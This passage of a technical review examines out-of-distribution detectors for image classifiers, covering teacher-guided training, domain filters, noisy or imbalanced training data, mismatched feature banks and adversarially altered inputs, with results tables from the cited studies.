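5. Discard the teacher and h, then build the detector from the classifier's features as usual.

The second term is low when the prediction points in the same direction as the target. To keep this term low, the classifier has to retain visual information that cross-entropy alone would let it discard. The method needs no OOD images and adds no computation after training.

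Subtracting μ removes whatever all the training images have in common, so training on the target teaches the classifier features that describe differences between slides, rather than to recognize slides in general. Any benefit for detecting digits or photographs must come from those features also responding to other kinds of image.

On ResNet-50, the method lowered average FPR95 for all three distance-based scores:

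| Score | Other domains, ordinary | Other domains, teacher-guided | Unseen classes, ordinary | Unseen classes, teacher-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 34.98% | 22.71% | 70.28% | 68.39% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.55% | 13.94% | 70.12% | 59.07% |
| ViM | 26.43% | 15.65% | 70.12% | 60.68% |

The paper's abstract gives the gains on other domains as 12.87 points for kNN, 11.61 for Mahalanobis and 10.78 for ViM. The kNN figure should be 12.27, according to both the averages above and the results for each dataset. The Mahalanobis gain is less certain, because averaging the results for the eight datasets gives a fall in FPR95 of only 6.88 points, from 22.47% to 15.59%, with slight rises on waste and yoga.

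The gains also don't closely follow the change in effective rank, although the paper describes them as proportional. On satellite images, effective rank rose from 8.1 to 15.9 and the kNN FPR95 fell by 26.6 points. On yoga, effective rank rose from 4.5 to 47.0, but FPR95 fell by only 5.6 points. On waste, average effective rank fell from 79.0 to 64.9, but detection still improved a little. The extra target may help in ways effective rank doesn't capture, such as by making the classifier more accurate. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.2% on rocks and from 52.9% to 57.8% on food, though it fell from 84.8% to 80.7% on yoga.

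The method barely improved a classifier that itself started as DINOv2, lowering the Mahalanobis FPR95 on other domains from 22.30% to 21.46%. The researchers suggest that such a classifier has less to learn from a teacher with the same starting point. The method is also worth testing before use with energy scores, because the energy score's FPR95 on clothing rose from 15.78% to 53.68%.

Supervised contrastive training, which helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, raised the kNN FPR95 for inputs from other domains to 44.39% but lowered it for unseen classes to 64.68%. The comparison is uneven because Yang and colleagues describe their contrastive network as trained from scratch, while the ordinary network started from ImageNet weights.

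### Filtering out other domains first

A simpler remedy is to keep using the frozen encoder. Yang and colleagues add a domain filter that measures the kNN distance in frozen DINOv2 features, with k = 50 and a threshold that accepts 99% of the training images. The filter flags inputs beyond the threshold and passes the rest to an ordinary detector that uses the classifier's own features.

With a kNN detector as the second stage, the filter cut average FPR95 on other domains from 25.8% to 2.5% over ten datasets. For six datasets, the group's two papers allow a comparison with teacher-guided training, from nearly the same starting points:

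| Training images | kNN, teacher-guided | kNN with domain filter |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 2.25% | 0.2% |
| Satellite images | 4.73% | 1.5% |
| Kidney tissue | 17.86% | 0.4% |
| Waste | 29.16% | 2.1% |
| Food | 50.50% | 2.3% |
| Rocks | 40.36% | 52.5% |

The filter failed on rocks because the training data contained outliers, such as a photograph of a marble countertop, that pushed its threshold too high. Accepting 98% of the training images instead of 99% lowered the FPR95 to 27.9%. Developers can check for this problem by inspecting the training images with the largest distances.

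The filter requires running a second network on every input, whereas teacher-guided training does not. If the extra computation is acceptable, the filter is the better protection against inputs from other domains, based on the available evidence. It does not help detect unseen classes within the domain, for which the kNN detector's average FPR95 stayed at about 64%. A pathology system could therefore reliably reject a chest X-ray and still accept most slides of a tissue type absent from its training data.

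## Faulty training data, outdated banks and deliberately altered inputs

Most of the evidence so far is for detectors with clean training data and a bank of stored features that matches the network. In practice, the training data may be faulty, the bank may not match the network, and someone may alter inputs to fool the detector.

### Small training sets

A small training set gives the network less to learn from, leaves fewer stored neighbours near each new input from a familiar class, and makes the covariance harder to estimate. The weaker network probably harms detection most. Sun and colleagues found that detection worsened only slightly when they stored just 1% of the ImageNet bank, but their network had trained on all the images.

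In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) shrank the training set and the bank together. They trained small networks on handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of clothing, letters and characters from other scripts. Their kNN detector compared logits instead of penultimate features. The table gives AUROC averaged over four OOD datasets. The softmax entropy score rises as the classifier spreads its probability over more classes.

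| Training images | Accuracy | Softmax entropy | kNN | Bayesian kNN with class term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% | 0.468 | 0.860 | 0.904 |
| 1,000 | 88.3% | 0.733 | 0.854 | 0.938 |
| 5,000 | 97.0% | 0.794 | 0.922 | 0.964 |

The last column shows results for their remedy, which combines a Bayesian neural network with a class term. The Bayesian network learns a range of plausible values for each weight, and the detector averages an image's logits over 500 networks drawn from those ranges. The class term lowers the score of an input that is close to one class and far from the others. With 500 training images, neither change helped by itself (0.846 for averaging and 0.849 for the class term), but together they raised the AUROC from 0.860 to 0.904. The Bayesian network was also the more accurate classifier, at 92.6%, which may explain part of the gain.

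kNN lost its advantage over softmax entropy on a pre-trained network. On a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, kNN scored 0.818 and softmax entropy 0.905.

For the Mahalanobis distance, a standard result for Gaussian data shows how large the covariance error is. If m is the number of features and ν is the number of training examples minus the number of classes, a new familiar input has an average squared distance of about:

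m · ν / (ν − m − 1)

With 512 features and ten classes, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of held-out images is 1% above the ideal value of 512 for 50,000 training examples, 11% above it for 5,000, and more than double for 1,000. Training images don't show this inflation, but setting the threshold on held-out images corrects for it. The ranking of images is still distorted, because the formula gives too much weight to directions that happened to vary little in the sample. Adding a small constant to every variance reduces this error, but it can also hide real signals in low-variance directions.

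### Rare classes under a single threshold

Researchers measure imbalance in training data with the imbalance ratio, which *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. If the largest class has 5,000 images and the ratio is 100, the smallest class has 50. With k = 50, which suited the full CIFAR-10 bank, the kNN distance of a new image in that smallest class is then its distance to the farthest member of the class.

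A detector can also wrongly reject more inputs from a rare class because that class's features are more spread out. Suppose a network computes one feature, and two known classes lie far apart, each following a Gaussian distribution. The detector measures the distance to the nearest class mean and accepts 95% of familiar inputs overall.

| | Common class | Rare class |
|---|---|---|
| Share of familiar inputs | 90% | 10% |
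| Standard deviation | 1 | 2 |
| False alarms with one threshold, 2.23 | 2.6% | 27% |
| False alarms with separate thresholds, 1.96 and 3.92 | 5% | 5% |

With one threshold for both classes, the detector rejects rare-class inputs ten times as often as common ones, and the rare class produces more than half of all false alarms despite supplying a tenth of the inputs. The Mahalanobis distance gives the same result, because a shared covariance divides both classes' distances by the same number. The overall acceptance rate is exactly 95%, so the problem shows only when the false-alarm rate is measured separately for each class.

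Separate thresholds equalise the rates, but the detector now accepts unfamiliar inputs up to a distance of 3.92 from the rare class's mean. The rare class's threshold is also hard to set because, with 20 held-out images, its true acceptance rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

Detectors can also miss OOD inputs when the training data is unbalanced. Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, report that such detectors often mistake OOD inputs for common classes and flag rare-class inputs as OOD. They train the network with an extra class for outliers and push that class away from both common and rare ones. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) attributes both errors to a bias in the score that differs between classes, and proposes a correction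 that also works with the Mahalanobis distance. Clipping the bank could increase errors on rare classes, as explained earlier.

### Wrong labels

The kNN distance doesn't use labels, so wrong labels harm it only through the features that the network learns. Wrong labels also distort the class means and covariance used to compute the Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose two equally common classes have means of −1 and 1 on a single feature, each with a variance of 0.01. The squared distance to the nearest class mean, divided by the variance, is 0 for a familiar input at 1 and 100 for an unfamiliar input at 0. If 20% of each class is mislabeled as the other and the features stay the same, the means move to −0.6 and 0.6, the variance rises to 0.65, and these scores become 0.25 and 0.55. The unfamiliar input now scores the same as a familiar one at 1.2, which is only two of the original standard deviations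 from its true class mean.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 detectors on 396 classifiers, many of them trained with wrong labels. The table gives AUROC for classifiers whose training labels contained real errors and were either assigned by people or collected from shopping websites. Each figure is the best result among several networks and training runs.

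| Training images | Wrong labels | Softmax | kNN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.913 | 0.936 | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 0.852 | 0.901 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17% | 0.851 | 0.877 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 0.825 | 0.863 | 0.867 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 0.799 | 0.833 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.750 |
| Clothing | 0% | 0.776 | 0.853 | 0.871 |
| Clothing | 38% | 0.660 | 0.855 | 0.910 |

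Picking the best run makes the figures optimistic and somewhat erratic, which is probably why the Mahalanobis distance did better with 17% wrong labels than with 9%. Both distances still beat the softmax probability in every row, and wrong labels didn't make them any worse on clothing.

A classifier trained on wrong labels makes more mistakes, and the softmax probability poorly distinguishes those mistakes from OOD inputs. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared only misclassified ID images with OOD images, the softmax probability had a median AUROC of about 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance reached at least 0.6, while kNN stayed at or below 0.55.

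A builder can look for wrong labels by listing stored images whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different label. This may fail late in training, because a network that has memorised a wrong label tends to place the image near others with that label. Features from earlier in training or from a separate encoder are more reliable for this check.

Stopping training early, when accuracy on a clean validation set peaked, improved almost all the detectors. The Mahalanobis distance also worked better with class means and covariance computed from the large training set than from the much smaller clean validation set, even when over 30% of the training labels were wrong.

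Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, change the training itself. Their method, NOODLE, combines two steps:

1. A loss correction estimates how often each true class receives each wrong label and allows for this during training.
2. A penalty discourages features outside a few main directions, usually one per class.

The table gives average FPR95 over six OOD datasets for a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10.

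| Wrong labels | Mahalanobis | kNN | kNN, loss correction only | NOODLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 21.1% | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| 40%, human errors | 53.6% | 32.5% | 36.3% | 27.9% |
| 50%, random errors | 55.7% | 49.7% | 31.4% | 27.3% |

Loss correction alone helped greatly with random label errors but not with human ones, which depend on the image as well as the class. NOODLE did best in each row, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because some of the comparison detectors may not have worked as intended. One of them, SSD+, had an FPR95 of 99.1% even with clean labels, against 16.5% in Sun and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10. The penalty also suppresses the directions that can reveal inputs from other visual domains, so NOODLE needs testing before use on a single-domain classifier.

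### Unfamiliar examples left in the training data

In Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' study, every mislabelled image belonged to one of the known classes. A training set can also contain images that belong to none of them, like the marble countertop among the rocks. Most of what follows is inference from how the scores work.

For a kNN detector, stray images matter once the bank holds at least k similar ones. With k = 50, ten strays have little effect on the score of a new input like them. With 500, or 1% of a CIFAR-10 bank, the new input has 50 close neighbours and looks entirely familiar.

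The Mahalanobis distance changes more gradually. Suppose ten equally large classes share a covariance, and strays make up 10% of one class, or 1% of all the images. The strays lie ten standard deviations from that class's true mean along one direction, so a new input like them should have a squared distance of 100. But including the strays shifts the estimated class mean one standard deviation towards them and raises the shared variance in that direction from 1 to 1.9, which reduces the squared distance to 81/1.9, or about 43.

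In Balachandran's test with office memos, removing the memos from the training data and retraining raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.937. This suggests how much damage such examples can do, but the memos were a whole class with its own label, so a few stray examples should do less harm.

Isolated strays are easy to find because they are far from the rest of the bank. Similar strays are harder to find because they are close to one another, so a builder should also check small clusters. Deleting strays from the bank may not be enough. If they were labeled as a known class, training has probably given them features similar to that class's, and the network needs retraining without them.

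### Banks that no longer match

Retraining a network can change the meaning of every feature, even if its accuracy stays the same. In the circle example, the stored classes were centred on 10° and 100°, and the threshold was 0.35. Suppose retraining rotates every feature by 45°, but the builder keeps the old bank. The angles between the images' features don't change, so the new classifier can be just as accurate.

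| Input | Old angle | New angle | Distance from the old bank | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10° | 55° | 0.601 | Flag |
| Unfamiliar | 55° | 100° | 0.174 | Accept |

Both decisions are now wrong. This example is inferred from the geometry, not measured, and light fine-tuning would usually move features less than this. It is safest to rebuild the bank, or the means and covariance, after every change to the network's weights, and then set the threshold again.

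Testing the detector on 1,000 held-out familiar images can reveal a mismatch. A detector meant to accept 95% of familiar images should reject about 50 of these, so fewer than roughly 36 or more than roughly 64 rejections is a warning sign.

The same check misses a change in the familiar data, such as a new camera, because the held-out images are as old as the bank. Detecting such a change requires recent inputs that a person has confirmed as familiar. If the network still classifies them correctly, adding their features to the bank and resetting the threshold may be enough. Automatically adding every input the detector accepts is risky, because each unfamiliar input accepted by mistake would make similar inputs look more familiar.

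### Deliberately altered inputs

An attacker can move an unfamiliar image's features close to the training features by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change by the penultimate layer. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) found this weakness in several detectors, including one based on Mahalanobis distance.

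Better networks are still vulnerable to deliberately altered inputs. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, a single brightness step in an ordinary image file, lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.980 to 0.413, that of the relative Mahalanobis distance from 0.971 to 0.718, and that of the maximum softmax probability from 0.943 to 0.275. Averaging the scores of several networks also made detection more robust. These results come from 128 altered images and a fairly simple attack, so a stronger attack might reduce the relative distance's advantage.

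Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, allowed changes of up to 8/255 and also altered familiar images to make them look unfamiliar. The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

| Network | Score | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Mahalanobis | 0.885 | 0.043 |
| Adversarial training | Mahalanobis | 0.814 | 0.256 |
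| SODEF | Mahalanobis | 0.754 | 0.577 |
| AROS | Its own classifier | 0.882 | 0.801 |

With ordinary training, the attack almost completely reversed the ranking. Detection was still worse than guessing after adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered images with their correct labels. *HALO* (2025) illustrates why with a small two-dimensional example. Training on altered familiar inputs protects the boundaries between known classes, but protecting the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs also requires training on altered outliers.

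SODEF and AROS pass the features through a layer designed to return them to a stable point after a small disturbance. AROS, Mirzaei and Mathis's method, also creates artificial outliers from sparse regions around the training features and trains a final layer to separate these outliers from familiar features. Its AUROC fell to 0.764 under the strongest attack they tried. AROS replaces the distance score instead of protecting it, and it requires extra training.

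These attacks targeted Mahalanobis scores and other detectors, not kNN. A kNN detector uses the same kind of features, so it is probably vulnerable too, but this is an inference.

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested kNN on familiar images altered to fool the classifier, with no attempt to fool the detector. The table gives AUROC for telling these altered images from unaltered ones.

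| Network and attack | Softmax | kNN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, strong attack | 0.436 | 0.692 | 0.845 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, strong attack | 0.041 | 0.557 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, smallest change that works | 0.608 | 0.581 | 0.492 |

The Mahalanobis distance detected the strong attack on ImageNet almost perfectly but was no better than guessing when the attack made only the smallest change needed to fool the classifier. A likely reason is that a strong attack pushes features far past the classifier's boundary into unusual regions, while a minimal attack stops just past the boundary. Detecting attacks aimed only at the classifier is therefore weak evidence that the detector can withstand an attacker who also targets it.

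A recent defence works without retraining. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, add random noise to 25 copies of an input and score each copy. Their method, ROSS, takes the median score M and measures how much the scores vary, using their median absolute deviation σ. If T is the level that 95% of familiar inputs exceed, an input with M above T receives:

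ROSS(x) = T + (M − T) · (1 + λ/σ)

A higher score means a more familiar input. Inputs whose median score is below T keep that median as their final score. With T = 5 and λ = 0.05, an input with a median of 8 and a σ of 0.05 scores 11, while one with the same median and a σ of 0.5 scores 8.3, so ROSS ranks the input with steadier scores as more familiar.

The main tests of ROSS include neither kNN nor the Mahalanobis distance. The most similar score tested is fDBD, which estimates how far an input's features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries. On CIFAR-10, ROSS raised fDBD's AUROC from 0.179 to 0.588 when inputs were changed by up to 8/255 to make them look familiar, and from 0.695 to 0.810 when the changes were up to 2/255. The attacks targeted the original score rather than the smoothed one, and this favours the defence.

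An altered image can look ordinary and have an ordinary distance score, so a builder can't rely on the score to detect an attack. Lee and colleagues point out that a direct attack on their detector requires its class means and covariance, which come from the training data. Keeping these statistics private makes an attack harder but doesn't make the features less sensitive to small changes.
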